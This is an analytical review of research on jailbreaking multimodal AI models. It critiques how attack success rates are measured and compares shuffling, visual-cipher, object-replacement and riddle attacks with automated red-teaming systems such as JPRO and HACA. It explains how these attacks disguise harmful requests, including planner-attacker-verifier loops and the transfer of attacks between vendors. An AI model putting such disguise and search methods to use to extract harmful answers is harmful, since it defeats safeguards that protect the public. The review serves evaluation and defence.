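*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect with Llama 2. Settings that made the answers more varied left the average single-try success rate at about 20%, but greatly increased the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries. Many requests had gone from almost no chance of success on each try to a small chance, which adds up over many tries.

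In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to a version of Llama 2, fifty times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. An earlier study had reported 31% for one try, and the best of its 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the judges differed. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a best-of-k rate for a new attack show that it beats plain repetition. SI-Attack's evaluation doesn't include that comparison.

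Some of the published figures still help to separate the two effects. A single random shuffle succeeded on 28.87% of the illegal-activity questions, about twice the 13.40% for the originals. With 97 requests, chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. This difference is the fairest measure of shuffling's effect on GPT-4o for these questions, and it is much smaller than the headline result.

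The tries in SI-Attack were clearly correlated. Ten independent tries at 28.87% would have succeeded on about 97% of the requests, but the attack reached 80.41%. Raising the limit to twenty queries brought the rate to 81.44%, only one more request. Nearly every shuffled order failed on about a fifth of the requests. Plain repetition would probably level off in the same way, so its true success rate is likely well below 76%.

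The same arithmetic gives a limit for each model on the two main sets, assuming each original request was tried once. The next table compares these limits with SI-Attack's results.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench: limit for ten plain tries | MM-SafetyBench: SI-Attack | HADES: limit for ten plain tries | HADES: SI-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 68.57% | 42% | 60.53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 47.20% | 4% | 10.27% |
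| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91% | 71.25% | 34% | 65.47% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 98% | 68.63% | 66% | 82.67% |

Averaged over all of MM-SafetyBench, SI-Attack never exceeded the limit for ten plain tries, so the averages are not evidence that shuffling did more than repetition would have. On HADES, it exceeded the limit for all four models. Claude's limit is very uncertain because it rests on only three successes, but the gaps for GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen are too wide for extra tries to explain. Extra tries also can't explain GPT-4o's result on the MM-SafetyBench questions about illegal activity with the phrase written in the image, where the rate rose from 3.09% to 92.78% and ten plain tries could have reached about 27%.

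Shuffling therefore changed the outcome, at least for requests that the models almost always refused in their original form. The amount of harmful help the attacker obtained is less certain, because the estimate depends on the judge.

### One judge for the search and the score

ChatGPT-3.5's scores determined both when each search could stop and the final success rate, so a harmless answer that it wrongly scored as harmful could count as a success. Suppose it wrongly gives 5% of harmless answers a score of 4 or more. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then appear to fail 5% of the time with one try per request, and 40% of the time with ten independent tries, since 1 − 0.95^10 = 0.401. The unshuffled requests apparently got one try each and the shuffled ones got up to ten, so scoring mistakes could inflate the shuffled success rate more.

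Strange inputs may also lead to answers that are harder to judge. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to a shuffled request by describing the picture's objects and mood. The answer mentioned the forbidden subject throughout but contained no usable instructions, and the judge still gave it a 5. One example doesn't establish an error rate, but it shows how shuffling could push the success rate past the limit for plain tries without giving an attacker anything useful.

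Using a second judge for the final score may not solve the problem. When Chouldechova and colleagues used one model to select the best of many answers and another to score it, the success rate was only modestly lower than with a single judge. But the two models were trained on the same kind of data and probably made similar mistakes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked automatic judgements against human ones for five text attacks on open models. In one comparison, an attack that samples many variants of each request had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correcting for harmless answers that the judge had flagged. The study recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request, whereas SI-Attack stops at the first. Human ratings of a sample of SI-Attack's successes would show how many were real, but Zhao and colleagues justify their choice of judge by citing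 earlier findings that GPT models come closest to human judgement.

A later study, *GAMBIT* (2026), which uses SI-Attack as a comparison method on the HADES set, runs an attack five times per request and counts a success if any run produces a harmful answer. If every run included a full search of ten queries, one request could get fifty attempts.

### Tests on later models

Vendors have since replaced all four commercial models in the original experiment. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested SI-Attack on several successors with its own set of requests and a stricter rule for success. An answer had to be harmful, fit the request, and contain a reasonable amount of detail. The paper also tested the MM-SafetyBench attack, which provides a comparison without shuffling.

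| Model | MM-SafetyBench attack, unshuffled | SI-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.14% | 6.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.22% | 16.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.87% | 3.47% |

Shuffling no longer has a large advantage. The shuffled and unshuffled attacks differ by about one percentage point or less on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the unshuffled attack worked better on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shuffling also did worse on some open models. On DeepSeek-VL2, it succeeded 2.60% of the time, compared with 28.95% for the unshuffled attack. The answers to shuffled requests scored lower on relevance and detail. The model may have had trouble understanding the requests, but refusals would also lower these scores.

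Vendors may have trained the newer commercial models on distorted requests, but the test conditions could also explain much of the change. Jia and colleagues don't state how many queries they allowed SI-Attack. If they allowed fewer than ten, the attack lost much of what had made it effective on GPT-4o. Their rule for success would also exclude answers like Claude's description of the picture. The choice of requests and judge matters too, since the MM-SafetyBench attack succeeded 2.87% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4 in Jia and colleagues' study and 15.24% in *DMN*.

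A model that resists shuffling can still be vulnerable to other disguised requests. In the same tests by Jia and colleagues, an attack called MML, which transforms a request into a form the model must decode, succeeded 50.67% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.27% on GPT-5. Another, CS-DJ, which distracts the model with additional images, succeeded 14.27% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4, about four times the rate of SI-Attack. Both rely on the gap that Zhao and colleagues described between what a model can work out and what its safeguards recognise.

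A more controlled comparison between generations suggests slower progress than the drop from 68.57% on GPT-4o to 6.13% on GPT-5. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) gave newer models the same prompts an earlier study had used on their predecessors, and had people rate the answers. The attack success rate fell from 19.2% to 14.7% for OpenAI's model and declined in three of the four model families. Those prompts didn't use shuffling, so the study can't show whether OpenAI fixed that weakness, but many other attacks still worked on GPT-5.

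## Four visual attacks compared with text versions of themselves

Comparing shuffled words with shuffled pictures can't show whether text or images are the weaker side of a model, because the two changes aren't equivalent. A fairer test applies the same disguise in both forms. In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubinski and colleagues (2026) compared four visual attacks with text versions of the same attacks on four commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2) and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family.

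In their most striking result, requests to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a code of picture symbols succeeded 40.9% of the time, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent code in text. Azulay and colleagues see such results as evidence of a "cross-modality alignment gap", meaning that safety training on text doesn't automatically protect a model against harmful intent expressed through images. Across all their comparisons, however, the image and text versions had almost the same average success rate, about 37%.

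### The disguises and their text versions

All four attacks keep the most harmful words out of the typed message, and none requires access to the model's internals.

- In the visual cipher, a row of symbols stands for the words of the request, and the model decodes it with a key.
- In object replacement, a harmless object takes the place of a dangerous one in a picture, while the surroundings still suggest the original.
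- In text replacement, harmless lettering takes the place of a harmful word in an image such as a book cover, whose design still suggests the original word.
- In the analogy riddle, the solution to a picture puzzle is a forbidden concept, and the typed request refers to that solution.

Each attack has a text-only counterpart. For the riddles, a language model wrote each puzzle as text, and an image generator then drew it. The drawing can lose information from the text, so the two versions may differ in difficulty even though they have the same solution. The two replacement attacks share one text version, which makes their comparisons less independent than the others.

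### 159 requests and three judges

The harmful requests come from *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark designed to make jailbreak studies comparable. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues had found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in earlier work. With some judges, changing only the length of the answers shifted the attack success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench contains 510 harmful requests, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image. Mazeika and colleagues chose requests that violate laws or norms, so that most reasonable people wouldn't want a public model to fulfil them. They also included many requests for help that would be hard to get from a search engine. Azulay and colleagues started from 159 of the requests, which cover all seven of the benchmark's topics except copyright.

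Three language models classified each answer as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. Partial and full compliance both counted as success, and the majority of the three models decided the result. An answer that gave harmful details and then ended in a refusal could still count as full compliance.

The judges were unanimous in 84.3% of cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether a model had complied or misunderstood, and only 3.8% involved refusal. The refusal counts are therefore more reliable than the split between successes and misunderstandings.

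Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models attacked. A judge that is too lenient or too strict would affect both versions of an attack, so such bias matters less for comparing the two than for the absolute rates. It could still affect the comparison if one version produces more ambiguous answers.

The cipher and replacement attacks had five tries per request and counted as successful if any try worked. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the visual cipher succeeded 15.1% of the time on one try and 40.9% within five, while the text cipher rose from 4.4% to 10.7%. For the riddles, Azulay and colleagues used several puzzles for each hidden concept and counted a success if any combination of puzzles worked. The riddle rates are therefore hard to compare with those of the other attacks, although the text and picture riddles followed the same rule.

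### Eleven of 24 pairs

The table gives the attack success rate for the text version and then for the image version. The last row averages the six models.

| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Analogy riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
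| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | 17.0% → 6.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |
| Average | 48.8% → 55.8% | 28.6% → 31.7% | 28.6% → 36.4% | 43.8% → 25.6% |

The image version scored higher in 11 of the 24 pairs: four of the six for ciphers, three for object replacement, four for text replacement and none for riddles. The paper's table has only 23 pairs because it leaves out the text riddle for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 17.0% comes from the project's website.

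Some of these differences are tiny. Each of the 159 requests counts for about 0.6 percentage points. GPT-5.2's cipher results of 5.7% and 8.2% are 9 and 13 requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-VL-235B, the text cipher was ahead by a single request.

Twelve pairs differ by more than ten points. The image version was ahead in five of them and the text version in seven, six of which are riddles. Without the riddles, most of these large differences suggest that the models are weaker against images. Whether to count the riddles depends on why their image versions failed, and the judges' labels provide some evidence about that.

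The shared text version also affects the count, because the 24 comparisons use only 18 separate text results. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for two of the five large differences in favour of images, and both depend on the same text result of 19.0%. If that text version happened to work poorly on this model, both visual attacks would look strong by comparison.

The text and image versions of an attack didn't always include exactly the same requests either. For text replacement on Claude Haiku 4.5, the published percentages correspond to 12 successes in 148 requests for the text version and 18 in 139 for the image version.

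In three pairs, whether the image or text version worked better depended on the number of tries. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the image version of text replacement succeeded less often than the text version after one try (3.6% compared with 6.1%) but more often after five.

### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

Attaching any image can change how readily a model refuses, so part of each difference may be unrelated to the disguise. Zhang and colleagues, who found this effect with blank images, also tested it on 100 HarmBench requests, using four text disguises. They sent the disguised requests to Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller relative of the two open models here, with and without a blank image. The image lowered the attack success rate by 10 points for one disguise and 12 for another. It raised the rate by 10 points for a third, but that increase fell just short of statistical significance.

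Half of the 24 differences that Azulay and colleagues measured are smaller than ten points. A text version with a blank image attached would have helped separate the effect of the visual disguise from the effect of adding an image.

This problem probably doesn't explain Claude Haiku 4.5's cipher result. The 30-point difference is much larger, and a blank image made the related Claude Sonnet 4.6 more cautious. If Haiku reacts the same way, the symbols weakened its safeguards by more than 30 points.

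The difference between the two versions on Claude also varied greatly by topic. On cybercrime requests, the attack succeeded 6.1% of the time with the text cipher and 72.7% with symbols, which accounts for 22 of the 48 additional successes. On misinformation, both versions succeeded 33.3% of the time. Azulay and colleagues don't explain why cybercrime stands out. Claude may have depended more on recognising particular words in cybercrime requests, but nobody has tested this.

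GPT-5.2's results differ even more sharply by topic than its overall rates show. It gave no harmful answers to requests about chemical and biological weapons or drugs in any of the seven versions of the attacks. On misinformation, the success rates ranged from 29.6% to 59.3%. Of the 13 requests on which the visual cipher succeeded, 11 were about misinformation. Each topic contains at most a few dozen requests, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the pattern appears in both text and images. This suggests that GPT-5.2's safeguards depend more on the subject of a request than on its form.

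### How much of the claimed gap remains

The results support the claim that resistance to a disguise in text doesn't guarantee resistance to the same disguise in images. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most text ciphers but not picture ciphers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted text replacement much better in words than in pictures. The results don't support the broader claim that models are generally more vulnerable to images than to text.

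A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only on images would also have underestimated the weakness, because the model gave harmful answers to 24.5% of the text riddles and 13.2% of the picture riddles. Azulay and colleagues use more cautious wording than "alignment gap" in the abstract on the project's website, where they describe the visual attacks' success rates, relative to those of the text versions, as "comparable — and sometimes substantially higher".

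The conference's lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* attributes the weakness to safety training that uses text examples almost exclusively. This explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to check. It also doesn't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both forms of the cipher about equally well while Gemini 3 Flash failed on nearly every request in either form.

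Older attacks usually succeeded less often than the new ones. Across the six models, HADES averaged 13.2%, and the version of the MM-SafetyBench attack that combines a picture with a written phrase averaged 25.0%. The test included no text versions of those attacks, so their results can't be used to compare text with images. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, FigStep succeeded slightly more often than any of the four new visual attacks, although its principle is much simpler.

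### When a model fails to understand the attack

The judges' separate label for misunderstanding makes it possible to distinguish models that refused from models that couldn't work out the request.

The next table divides all tries into refusals, misunderstandings and successes. The rates are lower than the earlier ones because a request no longer counts as a success just because one of its tries worked. The last column leaves out misunderstandings:

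success when understood = successes ÷ (all tries − misunderstandings)

| Model and attack | Refused | Misunderstood | Succeeded | Succeeded when understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text cipher | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, visual cipher | 45.8% | 37.2% | 17.0% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text riddle | 37.9% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, picture riddle | 25.8% | 67.8% | 6.4% | 20% |
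| Qwen3-VL-235B, text riddle | 27.1% | 38.1% | 34.8% | 56% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, picture riddle | 12.4% | 70.4% | 17.2% | 58% |

The picture riddles succeeded less often than the text riddles, but both models also refused them less often. The lower success rate therefore came from the models misunderstanding the riddles rather than from stronger safeguards. Azulay and colleagues found the same shift when they scored each request by its most harmful outcome. The share of misunderstandings was higher for picture riddles than for text riddles by 35.0 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 29.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 25.9 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 14.1 for GPT-5.2.

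For Qwen3-VL-235B, misunderstanding the riddle can account for the whole difference between text and pictures. When it understood the riddle, it gave a harmful answer 56% of the time for text and 58% for pictures. When Claude Haiku 4.5 understood the riddle, it still gave harmful answers less often for pictures (20%) than for text (40%), so misunderstanding explains only part of its result.

These last percentages are rough estimates. The riddles a model understands are probably the easier ones, and they may involve different subjects from those it misunderstands. The calculation also treats every refusal as a sign of understanding, although a model may refuse a strange request without solving the riddle.

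For Claude's ciphers, the correction instead widens the difference between text and images. Claude refused 95.2% of the text ciphers, which it nearly always understood, but fewer than half of the visual ones. More than a third of the visual attempts failed only because Claude couldn't read the code.

This is why Azulay and colleagues warn that better models could become more exposed. The success rate per try is the product of two numbers:

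success rate = share of tries understood × share of those that produce harmful answers

Claude Haiku 4.5 understood 62.8% of the visual cipher attempts and gave harmful answers to 27% of those, for the overall rate of 17.0% shown in the table. If a successor understood every cipher and refused no more often, the overall rate would rise to 27%. Under the same assumptions, the rate for Qwen3-VL-235B on the picture riddles would rise from 17.2% to 58%.

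The two Qwen models misunderstood between 45.5% and 64.2% of the replacement attack attempts, across both text and image forms, and refused at most 16.1%. Neither model refused much of what it understood, so better vision alone would probably make these attacks more effective too.

A more capable model may also be better at recognising harm. On the visual cipher, Gemini 3 Flash failed on 97.5% of the requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google's more capable line, failed on 14.5%. But on text replacement in images, Pro failed more often than Flash (48.6% compared with 32.8%), even though it did much better on the text version. One possible explanation is that Pro is better at interpreting images but not equally improved at refusing the harmful requests it finds in them. The two models also differ in many other ways that could explain the result.

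Mazeika and colleagues found no relation between size and robustness when they tested a large set of language models with text attacks. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily safer or more dangerous. A developer could track both capability and safety by reporting misunderstandings separately from refusals each time it tests a new model.

### Weaker refusal signals and persistent meaning

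Azulay and colleagues also looked inside the open Qwen3-VL models for a reason why a disguised request can succeed. They call these results preliminary.

In Qwen3-VL-32B, they measured how closely the activation h at each layer pointed along a refusal direction r, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests:

similarity = (r · h) ÷ (length of r × length of h)

A value of 1 means the activation points exactly along the refusal direction, and 0 means it has no component in that direction. The researchers took the highest value among the last three tokens of each input, which come just before the model's answer.

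In the late layers, openly harmful text produced the strongest refusal signal, and openly harmful images produced a moderate one. The signal nearly disappeared when harmless objects replaced the dangerous ones in the images, which is consistent with the attack's high success rate. But the text version of the replacement also weakened the signal substantially, so disguising the request seems to matter in either form. The difference between openly harmful text and openly harmful images is better evidence for a weakness specific to vision, and it fits the idea that images shift the model's internal representations.

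A single refusal direction may also be a poor measure for images. Li and colleagues searched ten open models for the neurons behind refusal. They could capture the models' response to harmful text with about five directions but needed at least 50 for harmful images. A visual request might therefore activate some safety mechanism that the refusal direction misses.

A second experiment, on Qwen3-VL-8B, tested whether the dangerous meaning survives the replacement. The researchers used 20 pictures of dangerous objects and edited copies with harmless objects in their place, and asked the model to name the object in one word. At each layer, they converted the activation into a score for every possible next word, much as Xu and colleagues did to find where refusal starts. They could then compare words for the dangerous object with words for its replacement:

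difference = score of dangerous word − score of harmless word

With the original pictures, dangerous and harmless words scored about the same in the early layers, but the dangerous words scored much higher in the middle and later layers. With the edited pictures, the harmless words gained in the early and middle layers. The dangerous words still scored high in later layers, then dropped near the output.

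In maps of the scores across each picture, the harmless words scored highest over the new object, while the dangerous words scored highest over parts of the surroundings. The model had apparently inferred the missing object from its context.

The model may have kept the dangerous meaning despite the fall near the output. The scores estimate the next word of the answer, and a request to name the object favours the visible one. Safety training may also suppress dangerous words in the final layers.

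Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model checks for harm before fully combining the object with its context, so it finds little to refuse and then uses the dangerous meaning in its answer. Their measurements are compatible with this account but don't establish it. The refusal signals and the word scores come from two different models, and naming an object is a harmless task. The researchers also didn't change the activations to test whether a stronger refusal signal would have stopped the attacks.

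*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tried such changes on two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. It took directions from harmful text that the models reliably refused and added them to the activations for risky combinations of image and text that the models had failed to refuse. Many of the directions substantially raised the tendency to refuse, and those from the layers where refusal arises affected risky inputs more than harmless ones.

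*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a similar result for images that models were asked to caption. Adding a refusal direction learned from text made Gemma 3, Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 refuse unsafe pictures more often, without safety training on images. But at some layers, this also made the models refuse safe pictures. Removing the main component that the visual inputs had in common helped separate safe pictures from unsafe ones.

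These interventions didn't use Azulay and colleagues' four attacks, so they don't show how well a correction would protect against symbols or riddles.

### Checking the answer instead of the input

An output classifier does not have to recognise each disguise, because it reads only the model's answer. A request may arrive as symbols, a scene or a puzzle, but a successful attack still produces a harmful answer in ordinary text. The classifier can let through a confused answer that contains nothing harmful.

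Azulay and colleagues tested a small open classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream-0.6B, on answers to the visual cipher. It flagged most of the harmful answers and rarely flagged a refusal. They attribute the misses partly to the classifier's small size and partly to the judges, who may have labelled some harmless answers as harmful.

The lay summary of *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* goes further, saying that a text classifier catches "the vast majority" of the attacks and urging AI companies to put one on every model. The published test covered only the cipher, so the classifier's performance on the replacement attacks and riddles is unknown.

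The test also compared harmful answers only with refusals, which are easy to distinguish from them. A classifier in a commercial product has to let through legitimate answers about crime, medicine or computer security. The experiment didn't measure how often the classifier would flag such answers by mistake, which would largely determine whether a vendor could use it.

An output classifier can fail too. Glukhov and colleagues warned that a jailbroken model could help a user get harmful content past an output filter by encoding its answer. Citing this warning, Mazeika and colleagues recommend combining filters with safeguards inside the model. Those internal safeguards matter even more for open models such as Qwen3-VL, because anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave the filter out.

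## Automated red-teaming and comparisons across vendors

Most attacks described so far began with a single idea for disguising a request. An automated red-teaming system chooses among many, builds the test inputs, and uses the target's answers to decide what to try next. Researchers can also run it on products from several vendors under the same conditions.

Automated red-teaming systems have obtained harmful answers from commercial models that resist nearly every request in older, fixed test sets. The results also show that a model can fail almost completely on an attack that a competitor's model always resists. A comparison led by Fudan University used stronger attacks on text than on images, which may explain why models appeared safer when a request included an image.

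### How the search works

*JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides red-teaming among several models. A planner chooses tactics from a library, such as role-play or splitting a request so that neither the image nor the text looks harmful alone. An attacker writes the message and describes a picture, which an image generator then draws. A modifier checks the picture against the plan and corrects it. A verifier then scores the target's answer from 1 to 5 on both harmfulness and relevance to the original request.

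If neither the harmfulness score nor the relevance score has fallen since the previous turn, the attacker continues the conversation with the verifier's advice. If either has fallen, it starts the plan again. For example, if harmfulness rises from 2 to 3 while relevance stays at 4, the attacker continues. If the next answer scores 4 for harmfulness but only 2 for relevance, the attacker starts again because the answer has drifted off the subject. JPRO counts a success only when an answer scores 5 on both.

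By default, JPRO makes five plans per request and allows seven turns for each, for a total of 35 turns, not counting restarts. Zhou and colleagues varied both limits in tests on GPT-4o, using a set of 2,000 harmful requests called RedTeam-2K. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Plans per request | One turn | Three turns | Five turns | Seven turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6.50% | 13.50% | 19.10% | 22.50% |
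| Three | 14.00% | 24.05% | 33.05% | 43.35% |
| Five | 15.45% | 34.05% | 47.30% | 60.95% |
| Seven | 14.75% | 37.90% | 49.20% | 61.25% |

The same system can therefore make GPT-4o look fairly safe or very unsafe, depending on the attack budget. Increasing the number of plans from five to seven made almost no difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the library contains too few tactics, or that GPT-4o always refuses some of the requests.

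Extra tries alone can raise a success rate, so the researchers measured the effect of the feedback by switching off the verifier's guidance. JPRO still succeeded 50.35% of the time, compared with 61.70% with full guidance. Feedback added about 11 percentage points, and most of JPRO's success came from trying many varied plans.

With the default budget, JPRO succeeded on 73.40% of the requests to GPT-4o mini, 67.45% of those to GPT-4.1 and 65.45% of those to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same requests sent as plain text succeeded at most 7.10% of the time on any of the four commercial models. FigStep succeeded between 13.85% and 30.20% of the time.

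When JPRO's most effective inputs against GPT-4o were sent unchanged to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45.80% succeeded. Unlike altered pixels, JPRO's pictures and messages rely on meanings that many models can recognize. An attacker could therefore search for effective inputs on one vendor's model and send only a few queries to another's, giving the second vendor little to detect.

Knowing an attack's tactics only partly helps a defender. Zhou and colleagues reduced JPRO's success rate on GPT-4o from 65.5% to 27.5% on HarmBench requests by building a detector for each of four JPRO tactics. They attribute the remaining successes to combinations of tactics that the detectors didn't cover.

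### Strategies as interchangeable parts

In *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) based their system, HACA, on such combinations. They broke published attacks down into 30 basic strategies and sorted these into three layers. Structural strategies change how the information is arranged, semantic ones change what the request seems to be about, and syntactic ones change individual characters or pixels. Each layer has five strategies for text and five for images.

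The planner takes one strategy from each of the six groups, which allows

5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 15,625 combinations

before it rules out those that conflict. Rearranging a picture, for instance, must not destroy a relation between objects that another strategy needs. General-purpose text and image models then create the input from the chosen strategies, so the researchers don't have to program each combination separately.

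With at most ten queries per request, HACA succeeded on 342 of 350 requests (97.71%) from the FigStep question set against both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It needed an average of 1.90 queries on GPT-5. Under the same limit on GPT-5, SI-Attack, the shuffling method, succeeded 15.71% of the time, and IDEATOR, an earlier system in which a multimodal model writes the attacks, succeeded 64.57% of the time.

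Adding image strategies to text strategies raised HACA's success rate only slightly. On 50 questions about illegal activity, HACA succeeded on 94% with text strategies alone and on 100% with both, a difference of three questions. Image strategies alone succeeded on only 24%, but in that test the typed text still contained the original harmful request. GPT-5 or an external filter could have blocked that text, so the 24% doesn't measure how well the model resists harmful images.

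Although the study appeared in August 2026, it used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Zhao and colleagues work at ByteDance, which develops the Doubao models, but they didn't test Doubao.

### Thirty-five attacks on the same requests

JPRO and HACA each compare one new system with a few older attacks. In *OpenRT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a common framework for 37 attacks and ran 35 of them on ten multimodal models. The other two require white-box access. All 35 used HarmBench requests, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 to 5. Only a 5, meaning full compliance, counted as a success.

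Of the attacks, 26 use only text and nine use images. The table shows some of them, with averages calculated from the published rates.

| Attack | Input | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Image | 2.0% | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| HADES | Image | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| MML | Image | 4.5% | 75.0% | 40.5% |
| IDEATOR | Image | 31.5% | 17.0% | 80.0% |
| JOOD | Image | 65.0% | 38.0% | 56.0% |
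| Mousetrap | Text | 97.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |
| X-Teaming | Text | 75.5% | 47.5% | 86.5% |
| EvoSynth | Text | 99.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |
| Average of 26 attacks | Text | 25.7% | 11.4% | 34.2% |
| Average of nine attacks | Image | 14.9% | 19.2% | 30.8% |

FigStep and HADES exposed almost no weakness to images in GPT-5.2, but IDEATOR, which writes new attacks for each request, succeeded on nearly a third of requests. X-Teaming and EvoSynth, in which several models cooperate to develop attacks, were among the most effective text methods. The main advantage of automated methods is that they can keep searching for new attacks after a vendor has trained its model to resist the published examples.

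A search isn't always necessary, however. JOOD, which transforms inputs into forms a model is unlikely to have seen in training, was the most successful image attack on GPT-5.2. Yet Wang and colleagues found that its successful prompts were almost identical from one request to the next, so a fixed set of attacks that included JOOD would also have exposed much of this weakness.

Using more tokens doesn't guarantee a higher success rate. GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates text prompts, made 9,705 calls and used 9.44 million tokens against GPT-5.2 but succeeded on only 11% of the requests. X-Teaming used roughly 1.6 to 3.3 million tokens and succeeded on 75.5%.

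The ranking of vendors depends on the attack. Mousetrap, which hides a request in layers of logic, succeeded on nearly every request to GPT-5.2 and on none to Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude did far worse than GPT-5.2 against MML, which makes the model decode a disguised request. An attacker who knows which product a company uses can choose an attack that works on it, so Claude's lower average attack success rate doesn't mean it is safer against every attacker.

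Because the conditions were the same, the results also show what changed between OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. MML's success rate fell from 68.0% to 4.5% and SI-Attack's from 45.0% to 3.0%, but Mousetrap's rose from 71.0% to 97.5%. An overall improvement can hide a new or worsening weakness, which a developer would notice only by rerunning old attacks on each release.

Wang and colleagues also describe a "critical modality gap", in which visual inputs often get past safeguards built for text. The averages give this limited support, since text attacks succeeded more often on eight of the ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only clear exception, and without the MML attack its average for image attacks would be about 12%, close to its average for text. The averages also depend on which attacks the framework includes, so they can't show whether models are more vulnerable to images or text in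 general.

Azulay and colleagues earlier measured a FigStep success rate of 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5, while OpenRT reports 1.5%. Both studies took their requests from HarmBench, but Azulay and colleagues allowed five tries and counted partial compliance, whereas OpenRT required full compliance. This could explain much of the difference if Claude often gave partial answers. GPT-5.2's rate hardly changed, at 3.8% and 2.0% respectively, so the two studies differ on which model is more vulnerable to FigStep.

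### The Fudan-led comparison of text and images

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five multimodal models and two image generators. It reports safe rates, the percentage of answers that a judge classified as harmless. The next table gives the safe rates under attack, the percentage of answers to text attacks that the judge classified as refusals, and the results on VLJailbreakBench, one of the three test sets in the image-and-text average.

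| Model | Text: safe | Text: refused | Image and text: safe | VLJailbreakBench only: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 54.26% | 80.76% | 97.24% | 98.54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.17% | 59.68% | 75.44% | 61.61% |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.42% | 42.07% | 78.89% | 60.57% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 46.39% | 66.69% | 68.34% | 45.65% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 31.43% | 38.52% | 58.68% | 41.72% |

All five models look safer when the attack includes an image, but the text and image attacks were not comparable. For text, the researchers applied 30 attacks to each of 100 requests. Some of these attacks took several turns and adapted to the model's answers, and the researchers found them consistently effective.

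For images, Ma and colleagues used three sets of attacks that didn't change in response to the model under test. The first was MM-SafetyBench, from 2023. The second was 360 pairs from JailbreakV-28K, which adapt jailbreak templates written for text models. The third was 2,738 pairs from VLJailbreakBench, which multimodal models had produced in adversarial conversations. Ma and colleagues left out attacks that query the target repeatedly because generating the images was slow and unstable.

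An open safety classifier called Qwen3Guard assessed both kinds of answers, but the scores aren't comparable because the requests and the strength of the attacks differed. The results therefore neither show nor rule out that an image makes these models safer.

Safe rates also depend on the image set. Gemini 3 Pro had a safe rate of 90.38% on MM-SafetyBench but 61.61% on VLJailbreakBench. Grok 4.1 Fast scored slightly lower on VLJailbreakBench than it did against text attacks, so its apparent advantage with images disappears on that benchmark.

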